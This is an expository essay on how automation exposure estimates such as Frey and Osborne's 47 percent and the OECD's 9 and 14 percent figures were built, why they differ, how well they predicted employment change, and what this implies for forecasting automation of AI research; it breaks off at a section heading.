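# What the track record of automation exposure estimates teaches about forecasting AI research automation

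## What exposure estimates measure and what a forecast of AI research automation needs

An exposure estimate rates how much of a job's work a technology could do or speed up. Economists have produced these estimates since 2013, at first for robots and machine learning and more recently for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results have differed several-fold. Economists using one method estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, while a method based on tasks instead of whole occupations gave a figure of 9 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

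AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing AI, including the engineering. Forecasting it requires describing what that work consists of, judging how much of it AI can do, and deciding what those judgements imply for the overall pace of research. Economists have taken the same steps for the rest of the labor market, and enough time has passed to compare their earlier estimates with what happened.

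### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most exposure estimates model a job as a bundle of tasks. The economist David Autor defined a task in 2013 as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Moving an object and performing a calculation are both tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses Autor's definition in its review of automation predictions.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, set out the standard version of the model. To make one unit of its product, a firm needs every task on a list done. For each task it compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine and picks the cheaper. Suppose a billing complaint takes a worker ten minutes at $24 an hour, or $4. Software that settles the complaint equally well for $2 gets the task; software that costs $5 does not, however capable it is. Workers and machines compete within a task, but one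 task cannot stand in for another: a car with a welded chassis and no brakes is unfinished.

A technology can replace the worker on a task, speed up the worker, or simplify the task so that someone with less skill can do it. Epoch AI's review criticizes much of the measurement literature for not clearly distinguishing these effects. Simplifying a task widens the pool of applicants and tends to push pay down. But when software takes over the easy parts of a job, pay can rise because the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify for it.

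The bundle of tasks in a job then changes in response. Bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers, and radiologists from reading film to planning interventions. Some tasks are new, such as flying drones or building phone apps. Whether total employment falls therefore depends on how much work machines take over, how much more customers buy once the product gets cheaper, and how many new tasks appear. The worst case for workers is what Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors call "so-so automation", in which a machine is barely better than the person it displaces. The worker loses the task, and the economy gains little output.

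The model compares the economy before and after a change, and in its basic form it assumes that displaced workers find other work at once. This limits its use for forecasting, because it doesn't estimate how long the transition takes.

### O\*NET and the tasks of one occupation

Researchers applying the model need lists of tasks, which they usually take from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks, skills and abilities each requires. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O\*NET. The database covers more than 900 occupations with about 20,000 task statements. Its staff also group these tasks into broader work activities, the most general of which number 41. A researcher can rate work at any of these levels.

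For example, O\*NET OnLine, the database's public site, lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives. They confer with customers, record each contact, work out charges, take payments, fill in contract forms, refund money, try to sell additional services, and pass unresolved grievances to other departments. They also investigate complaints, which can mean checking whether extreme weather explains a high utility bill, and recommend improvements to products or billing to keep the problem from recurring.

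Even this short list is hard to rate. The statement about conferring with customers covers giving information, taking orders, cancelling accounts and drawing out the details of a complaint, by telephone or in person. A system might manage some of these and fail at others. Another statement concerns the terms of insurance policies, which matter to a representative at an insurer but hardly to one at a furniture shop. The 13 statements also leave out some of what makes the job hard. O\*NET records separately, under work context, that 42 percent of the representatives surveyed said they deal with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day.

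### Four quantities in customer service

An exposure estimate describes what AI could do. Readers easily mistake it for a statement about what people use AI for, or about what happens to employment or output. In customer service, these have all differed.

To measure capability, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which develops Claude, used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. By this measure, language models could reach 90 percent of the task content of office and administrative occupations, a group that includes customer service representatives.

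To measure use, Massenkoff and McCrory built "observed exposure," which counts a task as covered only if usage records show people using AI for it at work. Tasks that Claude carries out on its own get full weight, tasks where it assists a person get half, and the average weights each task by its share of the working day. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a figure of 70.1 percent for customer service representatives, second only to computer programmers. That is unusually close to the ceiling set by capability; across computing and mathematical occupations, the figures are 94 percent for capability and 33 percent for use. A task counts as covered once enough work-related traffic appears, whatever share of the world's customer service that traffic represents, so the 70.1 percent figure does not mean that Claude answers 70 percent of customers' calls.

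Employment has changed far less than one might expect from either number. The United States had 2,814,000 customer service representatives in 2024, and according to TechInformed the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a fall of 5 percent by 2034. Worldwide, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put headcount in October 2026 at 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline is small but unusual for the industry. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. Earlier in 2026, Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* described overseas call centers as still growing fast and quoted an economist who thought AI was fueling the expansion. Both may be right, since Rogelberg was writing about offshore centers that work for American firms and Revelio Labs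 counts the whole world.

The totals also combine workers whose employment changed differently. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records and found that employment fell substantially among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as customer service, while it held steady among more experienced workers.

Output is another separate quantity. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed a company that introduced an AI assistant to its support agents in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour. Less skilled agents gained more than skilled ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese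 retailer Alibaba, found signs that such tools can disrupt the routines of the best performers.

None of these figures determines the others. If agents resolve 14 percent more issues per hour and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 12 percent fewer hours of work. With the same productivity gain, it needs as many hours as before if faster service leads customers to bring 14 percent more issues, and it has to hire if they bring 30 percent more. Sam Manning, who co-authored the 2023 ratings, writes in *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* that exposure scores cannot directly predict wages or employment, because they leave out the obstacles to adoption and any change in demand for what workers produce.

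### How the methods developed

Rating methods have changed along with the technology. In 2003 Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted tasks by whether a worker could do them by following explicit rules. In their model, computers replaced this routine work and complemented the rest. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could take over each of 70 whole occupations, then used nine O\*NET variables to extend the answers to other occupations. Between 2016 and 2018 Melanie Arntz and others went back to individual tasks and found far fewer jobs at high risk.

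The next group of studies, from 2018 to 2021, tried to measure exposure to machine learning in particular. Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had people score some 2,000 work activities against a rubric of 23 criteria. Michael Webb matched phrases such as "diagnose disease" in patent titles with similar phrases in O\*NET tasks, and Edward Felten and colleagues linked ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues scored exposure to language models, using both human raters and the language model GPT-4. Since 2025, researchers have turned to usage records, sorting conversations with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot by the O\*NET task or activity they resemble.

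These ratings become outdated, and language models now do much of the work that counted as non-routine, and so as safe, in 2003. The ratings also don't predict when tasks will be automated. As Epoch AI's review points out, they rank tasks by susceptibility, and only surveys that ask experts for a year produce a forecast in the ordinary sense. In one such survey, in 2022, Zach Stein-Perlman and colleagues asked 738 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do every task in four example occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

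### The work of an AI laboratory

The closest O\*NET occupation to that last job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", but its task statements are too general to be much use. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate list of more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Suppose a team suspects that a stricter filter on its training text would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth people's time and computing power that other teams in the laboratory also want. The team designs a comparison, perhaps between two small models that differ only in the filter, and chooses a test that would detect an improvement. It writes the code, builds both datasets and starts the training runs, which can occupy many chips for days and have to be watched for crashes or odd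 behavior. When the runs finish, the team has to work out whether a difference in scores comes from the filter, from chance or from a bug. It reports the result, and someone decides whether to repeat the process with a larger model.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, and research engineers, who write code, keep runs going and fix faults. In practice the roles overlap. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought that AI would automate engineering more readily than coming up with ideas. Both roles also depend on work that few people would call research, such as raising money, hiring, and buying and maintaining hardware.

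### Why people forecast its automation

Automating AI research attracts particular interest because it could create a feedback loop. AI that speeds up AI research helps produce better AI, which may speed up the research further. The computer scientist I. J. Good described an extreme version in 1964, in which machines smarter than people design still smarter ones and an "intelligence explosion" follows. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, policy experts and forecasters, warn that as more of the research is automated, people would understand and oversee less of it and have less time to react to its results. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is. Some observers see current tools as the start of the loop, while others think they are closer to earlier productivity tools such as the spreadsheet.

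The four quantities from customer service also apply inside a laboratory. Labor economists mostly care about employment, but for someone worried about a feedback loop, the number of researchers matters much less than output, meaning how fast AI improves. Output is also the hardest of the four to observe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) documents steep growth in its own researchers' use of AI agents, but warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with those measures. A follow-up that November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), classifies agent use as an input, and code changes and experiments as outputs. These outputs are still only intermediate steps toward a better model.

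Many forecasts in this field extend a trend, such as growth in computing power or in the length of task that AI can complete. Epoch AI objects that forecasters pick these trends because they are easy to measure, and that without a list of the tasks in AI research, nobody can tell how much of the job a trend covers. Someone then has to rate the tasks on that list, and Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective. A forecast also needs an assumption about what limits the research process as a whole. OpenAI observes that a failure at any step can constrain the entire research loop, that the tasks hardest to automate will absorb a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power is also a limit. Experts who make different assumptions about such bottlenecks can reach very different forecasts from the same ratings.

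Forecasts of AI research automation thus share their main components with exposure estimates. They also share a weakness that Epoch AI concedes: future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like how people do research now. Manning gives the older example of electric street lighting, which replaced lamplighters without doing their tasks any faster. Even a careful rating of those tasks would have missed this change.

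## Why one method found 47 percent of jobs at risk and another 9 percent

The 47 and 9 percent figures are both estimates of the share of US jobs in the early 2010s with an automation score of at least 0.7. Both are based on the same expert judgements about what machines could do, but the researchers used different methods to get from those judgements to a count of jobs.

### From 70 labelled occupations to 47 percent

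*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how much existing work computers and robots could take over. Carl Benedikt Frey studies technology and work at the University of Oxford, where Michael Osborne researches machine learning. The paper circulated for four years before a journal published it in 2017.

Frey and Osborne started with a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET task lists and job descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 for automatable or 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in it, assuming that enough data existed and that tasks could be simplified if necessary. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 occupations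 labelled 1 and dispute several of those labels, including the one for accountants and auditors.

That left 632 occupations without a label. Frey and Osborne argued that three kinds of work would remain hard to automate for another decade or two: handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and influencing people. They chose nine O\*NET variables to measure how much of these kinds of work each occupation requires. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent handling objects. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social skill. For most of these variables, O\*NET records the level an occupation needs. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges quickly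 into crates a medium one, and open-heart surgery a high one.

They linked these nine numbers to the labels with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that scores new cases by their resemblance to labelled ones. An occupation's nine numbers fix its position in a nine-dimensional space, and each position has a hidden score, f, which can be positive or negative. The method assumes that nearby positions have similar values of f. An occupation close to several with a label of 1 therefore gets a high f, and one that resembles none of the 70 gets an f near zero. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns f into a probability, so an f of 0 becomes 0.5 and an f of 2 becomes 0.88. Unlike an ordinary logistic regression, which gives each variable one fixed weight, a Gaussian process can let originality matter a great deal in occupations that need little dexterity and hardly at all in others.

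As a check, Frey and Osborne fitted the classifier to a random half of the 70 occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, the classifier scored the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for logistic regression. So the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine variables. But the check did not test whether the labels were right, because the labels used to fit the classifier and those used to judge its predictions came from the same workshop.

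Frey and Osborne then computed a probability for all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled, because they thought their own labels might be wrong. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) gives waiters as an example. The experts had thought the job could not be automated, but the classifier grouped it with automatable jobs because it closely resembled them.

Finally, Frey and Osborne divided the occupations at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and added up 2010 employment in each group. Of about 138 million jobs, 47 percent were in occupations above 0.7, 19 percent were in the middle group, and the remaining third were in occupations below 0.3. The high-risk group included most transport, factory and office support workers and many in sales and services. As the theory predicts, high-risk occupations require less originality than low-risk ones (an average level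 of 32 compared with 51), but contrary to the theory, they require more manual dexterity (36 compared with 22).

A score of 0.8 means an estimated 80 percent probability that machines could do all of an occupation's tasks, not that they could do 80 percent of them. Everyone in an occupation that scores above 0.7 counts as at risk, whatever tasks they individually do.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also separated feasibility from adoption: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." That number would also depend on wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance, none of which they modelled. Yet they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively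 soon". This gave some encouragement to readers who mistook the 47 percent for a forecast of job losses.

### From the same scores to 9 percent

Other researchers soon applied the American scores to other countries, assuming that an occupation is equally automatable everywhere. They estimated that 35 percent of jobs were at risk in Finland and 59 percent in Germany. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to scoring whole occupations, because firms usually automate tasks and people with the same job title often do different tasks.

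Arntz and colleagues took their data from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which individual workers report how often they do tasks such as selling, advising, persuading, reading invoices or writing reports. The survey has no information on whether a machine could do these tasks, so they used Frey and Osborne's probabilities as their measure of automatability and looked for the relationship between those probabilities and what American workers said they did.

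Arntz and colleagues first had to match workers to scores, but the American records gave only a broad occupational group for each worker. Suppose a worker's group contains occupations that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. They entered such a worker three times, once with each score, and gave the three copies equal weight. They then fitted a regression that predicted the score from workers' tasks, education, income, sex, sector, firm size and some other characteristics. If the regression predicted 0.8 for this worker, they raised the weight of the copy with 0.9, lowered the weight of the copy with 0.3, and fitted the regression again. They repeated the reweighting and fitting until the weights stopped changing.

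The regression then gives each worker a separate score, so a clerk who spends the day entering data can score higher than a clerk with the same title who spends it persuading clients. Scores were generally lower in jobs that required more education, cooperation with colleagues or influence over other people, and higher in jobs that involved a lot of selling, exchanging information or using fingers and hands.

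Only 9 percent of American workers had an automation probability of at least 0.7. The share also averaged 9 percent across 21 countries, and ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. The change of method lowered Germany's estimate from 59 percent to 12 percent.

Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini of the OECD repeated the exercise in 2018 for 32 countries. They fitted their model to Canadian workers because the Canadian sample has finer occupational codes, which made it easier to match each worker with the right score (Quintini, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, 2019). They also left out sex, income and other demographic variables. They found that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk, meaning at least a 70 percent chance of automation, and another 32 percent had a chance of between 50 and 70 percent (Business Council of British Columbia, *Automation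 Trends Around the World*, 2018). The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. In the United States it was 10 percent (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, *The future of employment revisited*, 2023).

### How a cut-off magnifies the gap

These headline figures all depend on how many jobs score above 0.7, and small changes in scores can move many jobs across that threshold.

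Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an automation risk score of 0.8. An occupation-based estimate counts all 100 as high risk. If the workers are instead scored individually, and 25 get 0.9, 70 get 0.68 and 5 get 0.4, a task-based estimate counts only the 25 as high risk. The average score falls by a tenth, from 0.80 to 0.72, but the number of workers at high risk falls by three quarters. Of the 75 workers no longer counted, 70 scored 0.68, so their jobs are rated only slightly less automatable than before.

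Scoring workers individually can also raise the count. If the occupation as a whole had scored 0.6, none of its workers would have counted as at risk, but individual scores might have put some of them above the threshold. The effect on the total depends on how the original scores were distributed.

The published distributions have very different shapes. Coelli and Borland plotted Frey and Osborne's probabilities and found that most were close to 0 or 1. When Arntz and colleagues plotted both distributions for American workers, the occupation-based scores had the same two peaks, while the task-based scores were closer to the middle. Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores are also concentrated in the middle. Osborne and Frey point out that the median job in this OECD study had a 48 percent probability of automation, although the study is known for its figure of 14 percent.

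Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would remove most of this disagreement. The OECD estimate would rise from 14 to 46 percent of jobs, because another 32 percent fall between 0.5 and 0.7. Frey and Osborne's estimate would rise from 47 percent to at most 66 percent, because it would include some of the 19 percent in their middle group. The larger estimate would then be less than one and a half times the smaller, compared with more than three times at 0.7. This comparison is rough, because one study covers the United States and the other covers 32 countries. Still, there is no basis in the labels or in either statistical model for treating 0.7 as the point where a job becomes automatable.

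The same arithmetic applies to any forecast that reports what share of AI research tasks score above some threshold. Two forecasters could agree closely about most tasks and still publish very different shares. Readers could see that they agreed only if both also published their scores.

### Frey's reply and the evidence on it

Osborne and Frey conceded in 2018 that their method ignores differences between workers in the same occupation, but thought that this variation "probably plays a minor role". They argued that taxi drivers and cashiers do essentially the same job everywhere. They doubted that differences among truck drivers, or within any other occupation, could explain the gap between 14 and 47 percent. They also complained that the OECD study did not show how scores were distributed within each occupation. Frey repeated this complaint to the New Statesman seven years after the original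 paper: "They don't show a single plot or figure on that".

Arntz and colleagues gave two examples in their earlier paper, using another American survey with detailed occupational codes. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 0.98, but only 24 percent of these clerks could do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who scored 0.92, the figure was 4 percent. The clerks do seem to differ from one another, but nearly all the salespeople work with other people. If contact with customers is hard to automate, then 0.92 was too high for the occupation as a whole, and variation among salespeople has little to do with that error. But Frey and Osborne wrote that cashiers and telemarketers deal with people all day without needing much social intelligence.

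Some arithmetic also supports Frey. If the task-based method only spread workers out around their occupation's original score, each occupation's average would stay the same. Bookkeeping clerks had a score of 0.98, and no score can exceed 1, so fewer than 7 in 100 of them could fall below 0.7, the high-risk threshold. But the task-based method put only 9 percent of all workers above that threshold. Even if all of them came from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent and scored a perfect 1, the average for that 47 percent would be at most about 0.76. Many of the original scores were close to 1, so the task-based method must have lowered the average scores of whole occupations as well as separating the workers within them.

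A regression predicts the average score among workers with similar characteristics. When those characteristics are an imperfect guide to the score, the predictions tend to lie closer to the middle than the scores themselves, and few come near 0 or 1. This would happen even if every bookkeeping clerk did identical work. It also fits the distribution that Arntz and colleagues report, in which both very low and very high scores became rarer, although real differences between workers could have contributed at both ends.

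Lorenz and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They asked 35 Austrian experts in industry and machine learning whether technology would replace a significant part of the characteristic tasks of common occupations within ten years. They then linked the answers to the tasks of individual German workers in PIAAC and used two kinds of model to predict scores for Austrian workers.

The first version resembled Frey and Osborne's. It used only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, and treated each as a yes or no. It put 45 percent of Austrian workers at high risk, even though it used the tasks of individual workers. The second version, like the regression in Arntz and colleagues, allowed values between 0 and 1. If 30 percent of the experts said yes to an occupation, the model used a value of 0.3. This version put 12 percent at high risk. The figure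 was 20 percent when Lorenz and colleagues reran it using the median tasks of each worker's occupation.

With the same survey of workers and the same experts, changing the model lowered the estimate from 45 to 12 percent, while accounting for individual variation lowered it from 20 to 12. The first comparison also reflects a difference in data, because the yes-or-no model left out every occupation on which the experts disagreed. This omission seems to matter a lot. When Lorenz and colleagues relaxed the required agreement from 75 to 50 percent, which let the doubtful occupations back in, the yes-or-no estimate moved towards the lower one, and when they raised it to 90 percent, the estimate went up. Frey and Osborne had likewise labelled only the occupations they felt sure about.

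The evidence for the effect of individual variation is stronger in the United States. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) report that, other things equal, the share of American jobs at high risk drops from 38 to 9 percent once they allow for the range of tasks within occupations. By this calculation, variation within occupations accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 47 and 9 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the Austrian result, where the same kind of change lowered the share by only 8 percentage points. The labels, the countries and the surveys of experts all differ, which could explain the discrepancy. The effect could also vary from one dataset to another, because it depends so much on how many workers happen to be just above the cut-off. Frey was right that the choice of model matters more than his critics allowed, but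 "a minor role" understates the effect of individual variation, which lowered the count by two fifths even in Austria.

Osborne and Frey also objected that Arntz and colleagues used personal characteristics to predict automatability. That approach rates a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades, which makes little sense if they do the same work. The criticism is fair, but it explains little of the gap, because Nedelkoska and Quintini dropped the demographic variables and still arrived at 10 percent for the United States.

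Osborne and Frey also argued that their model deserved more trust because it was better at predicting labels withheld from it. They compared the models by the measure described above, the chance that an automatable occupation scores higher than one that isn't, which depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave 0.6 to every automatable occupation and 0.4 to every other would get a perfect result and put nobody at high risk, so we can't use the measure to work out how many jobs belong above 0.7. Lorenz and colleagues also prefer the model that fits better, but theirs gives the lower estimate. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the experts' answers for workers held out of the fitting, compared with a little over 0.6 for the yes-or-no model. This comparison isn't decisive either, because the two models were predicting different versions of those answers.

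Another objection to task-based estimates is that firms can reorganize work to suit a machine. Osborne and Frey write that farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor. A task-based estimate describes what workers do now, but a firm with a capable machine may be able to eliminate the hard-to-automate tasks that protect some of them. The economists on the other side think that workers adapt too. *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold, Arntz and colleagues, 2018) suggests that people specialize in niches of their profession that are difficult to automate, perhaps because they have already been shifting towards tasks that complement new technology. Both kinds of adjustment take time, and a survey of workers' tasks in a single year cannot measure either.

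### The same labels behind both figures

The estimates of 47, 9 and 14 percent all take their information about what machines can do from the 70 labels assigned at the Oxford workshop. If the workshop was wrong to label accountants automatable, the error raised Frey and Osborne's probabilities for similar occupations, and the regression in Arntz and colleagues passed it on to workers who do similar tasks. PIAAC could not correct the error because its questions did not cover what machines can do.

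The 9 percent figure relies on the same judgment about the technology as the 47 percent figure, but applies it to individual workers with a different model. Many readers mistook the lower figure for a more cautious guess about AI. If machines turn out to be much more capable than the workshop supposed, both figures are too low.

Agreement among the lower estimates is less impressive for the same reason. Lorenz and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used a different survey of workers and put 14 percent of jobs in the European Union at high risk. The low figures therefore do not depend on PIAAC, but this study also used the Oxford labels. An estimate of 15 percent for Germany is more independent because it did not use the workshop's judgements. Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes calculated the share of routine tasks in each occupation from a German occupational database, using a 2006 definition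 of routine work that reflects an older view of what computers can do.

Better evidence on capability has to come from new ratings. The Austrian survey was one attempt to collect them. Lassébie and Quintini (2022) made another at the OECD in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. They asked AI experts how far technology could replicate each of about 100 skills and abilities, then linked the answers to occupations through O\*NET.

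## What happened to the jobs rated at risk before language models

Frey and Osborne published their scores in 2013, and the OECD's task-based estimates use a survey from 2012. Economists could therefore compare both with several years of employment data before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

An estimate can correctly rank occupations from most to least affected and still be badly wrong about how many jobs disappear. It can also get both the ranking and the number of jobs lost right but miss the date by decades. Most published tests check only the ranking, which is where the estimates did best.

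### Which occupations grew least

OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reports a study by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez. They ranked 38 broad occupations by the share of jobs that Nedelkoska and Quintini had put at high risk. That share ran from 1 percent for chief executives to 50 percent for food preparation assistants. They then followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half and 18 percent in the safer half. These averages count every occupation equally, however many people work in it.

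The occupations that shrank included clerical support workers, printing workers and metalworkers, all in the riskier half of the ranking. But food preparation assistants, ranked most at risk, grew faster than any other occupation except information technology professionals. Countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 did not see slower employment growth either, and according to the OECD's online summary, their employment grew faster.

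Coelli and Borland tested how well Frey and Osborne's scores explained changes in employment across 701 American occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving large occupations more weight. Employment grew by 7.4 percent in occupations scoring 0.7 or more and by 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The relationship was clearer across the full range of scores, with employment in an occupation scoring 1 growing on average 6.6 percentage points less than in one scoring 0. Even so, the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

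Coelli and Borland then tested the older division of jobs into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive, which goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane. This division explained 8.2 percent of the variation alone and 8.4 percent together with the scores. Routine cognitive occupations, mostly office and sales jobs, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 percent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, so their scores largely repeated a prediction economists could have made in 2003.

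Frey and Osborne expected the need for dexterity to protect jobs, but the risk scores tend to be higher for occupations that need it. Their theory may have been a better guide than the scores. Between 2013 and 2018, the third of jobs that least needed dexterity and similar physical skills grew about 6 points less than the middle third, as the theory would suggest. But the third that needed them most grew no faster than the middle third, so Coelli and Borland treat this evidence as inconclusive.

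The scores did better in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020), where they explained 18.5 percent of the variation in growth among 100 groups of occupations from 2010 to 2019. This is probably because the groups were broader. The longer period cannot be the reason, because Coelli and Borland also tested 2010 to 2018 and got an even weaker result. Atalay notes that every measure predicts less well for individual occupations, so the scores may be fairly good at predicting whether clerks will do worse than nurses but poor at predicting which clerks will do worst. He also found a correlation of 0.79 between the scores and a measure of routine work.

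Some occupations had been shrinking long before anyone scored them. To account for this, Wynne and Derr, in *Will AI replace your job?*, calculated how much each occupation's growth rate changed between the decade to 2013 and the decade to 2023. They found no correlation between that change and Frey and Osborne's scores, which suggests that the scores picked out occupations that were already growing slowly. Automation may still have been a cause, because this test would not detect machines displacing workers at a steady rate across both decades.

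O\*NET provides a different measure, a rating of how automated each job already is. These ratings were only weakly related to changes in occupational employment between 2005 and 2015.

### How large the changes were

In *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Handel expects the share of American jobs in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations to fall by only 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030. Coelli and Borland's growth rates imply a similar pace, with the share falling from 48.3 percent in 2013 to about 47.5 percent in 2018.

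In a 2022 article, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculated that actually losing 47 percent of jobs over twenty years would require total employment to shrink by about a quarter each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9 percent of jobs in 1999.

Handel also collected the occupations that widely cited works on automation had used as examples, which should be the cases that best support those works. Earlier computers had little effect on some of these occupations, such as truck drivers, fast food workers and translators, so any job losses there would point to robots and AI. Employment in this group grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as total employment. The other occupations, including cashiers, programmers and telemarketers, had also been exposed to older computer technology,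 and their employment grew by 2.7 percent.

BLS had published a forecast for the same decade. Its forecasters project how much each industry will produce and how much labor that will take, then divide the labor among occupations according to the industry's usual mix of staff, adjusting the mix where they see reason to. Unlike an exposure score, the forecast gives an employment figure for a specific date. BLS forecast that total employment in Handel's occupations would grow 7.8 percent, and it grew 7.5 percent.

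That near-perfect total conceals large errors in both directions, as some of the individual occupations show:

| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | BLS forecast 2008–18 | Actual change 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Fast food and counter workers | +35% | +14% | +30% |
| Freight and warehouse laborers | +5% | −1% | +27% |
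| Heavy truck drivers | 0% | +13% | +9% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |

BLS got the direction right for seven of these eight occupations, but in six of the seven the change was much larger than it expected. In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2024) finds more widely that BLS often predicts the direction of change correctly but understates its total amount by a factor of two or three. In his most extreme example, the number of data scientists rose by 553 percent, against a forecast of 23 percent. Some of this caution is deliberate, as BLS says it generally adjusts for new technology conservatively and only where the evidence is convincing.

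A forecast should also beat the simplest alternative, assuming that each occupation will keep growing or shrinking as it did before. Maxim Massenkoff, who later worked on observed exposure, used language models to turn eight decades of BLS occupational outlooks into numbers. According to Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?*, he found that occupations with strong forecasts grew significantly more than those with weak ones, but that the forecasts were not much better than extrapolating the previous decade's growth.

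Handel's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. For 24 of his occupations, they include a 1999–2009 growth rate reasonably comparable with the later data. The BLS forecast for 2008–18 was closer to actual growth for 13 of them, and the earlier growth rate was closer for the other 11. Extrapolation did especially well for jobs already in steep decline. BLS expected the losses among programmers, journalists and telemarketers to ease, but they got worse.

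Studies disagree on whether exposure scores add anything to a BLS forecast. Atalay found that the forecast alone explained 25.6 percent of the variation in growth from 2010 to 2019, and that adding Frey and Osborne's scores raised this to 33.9 percent. Wynne and Derr found no relation between the scores and the errors in BLS forecasts. The different levels of detail may again explain the disagreement, but Atalay's evidence suggests the scores deserve some weight, at least for broad groups.

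Estimates of offshoring had a similar record. In the 2000s the economist Alan Blinder estimated that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad, because they require neither face-to-face contact nor presence at a particular site. Atalay combined Blinder's ratings with a similar index and found that occupations rated easier to move abroad grew more slowly. But the combined ratings explained only 6.5 percent of the variation in growth, about a third as much as Frey and Osborne's scores. American companies moved a good deal of both customer service and programming abroad, yet between 2008 and 2018 the number of customer service representatives in the United States rose by a third while the number of programmers fell by two fifths. Like the automation scores, Blinder's estimate did not include a forecast of how many jobs would actually move.

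### How long the changes took

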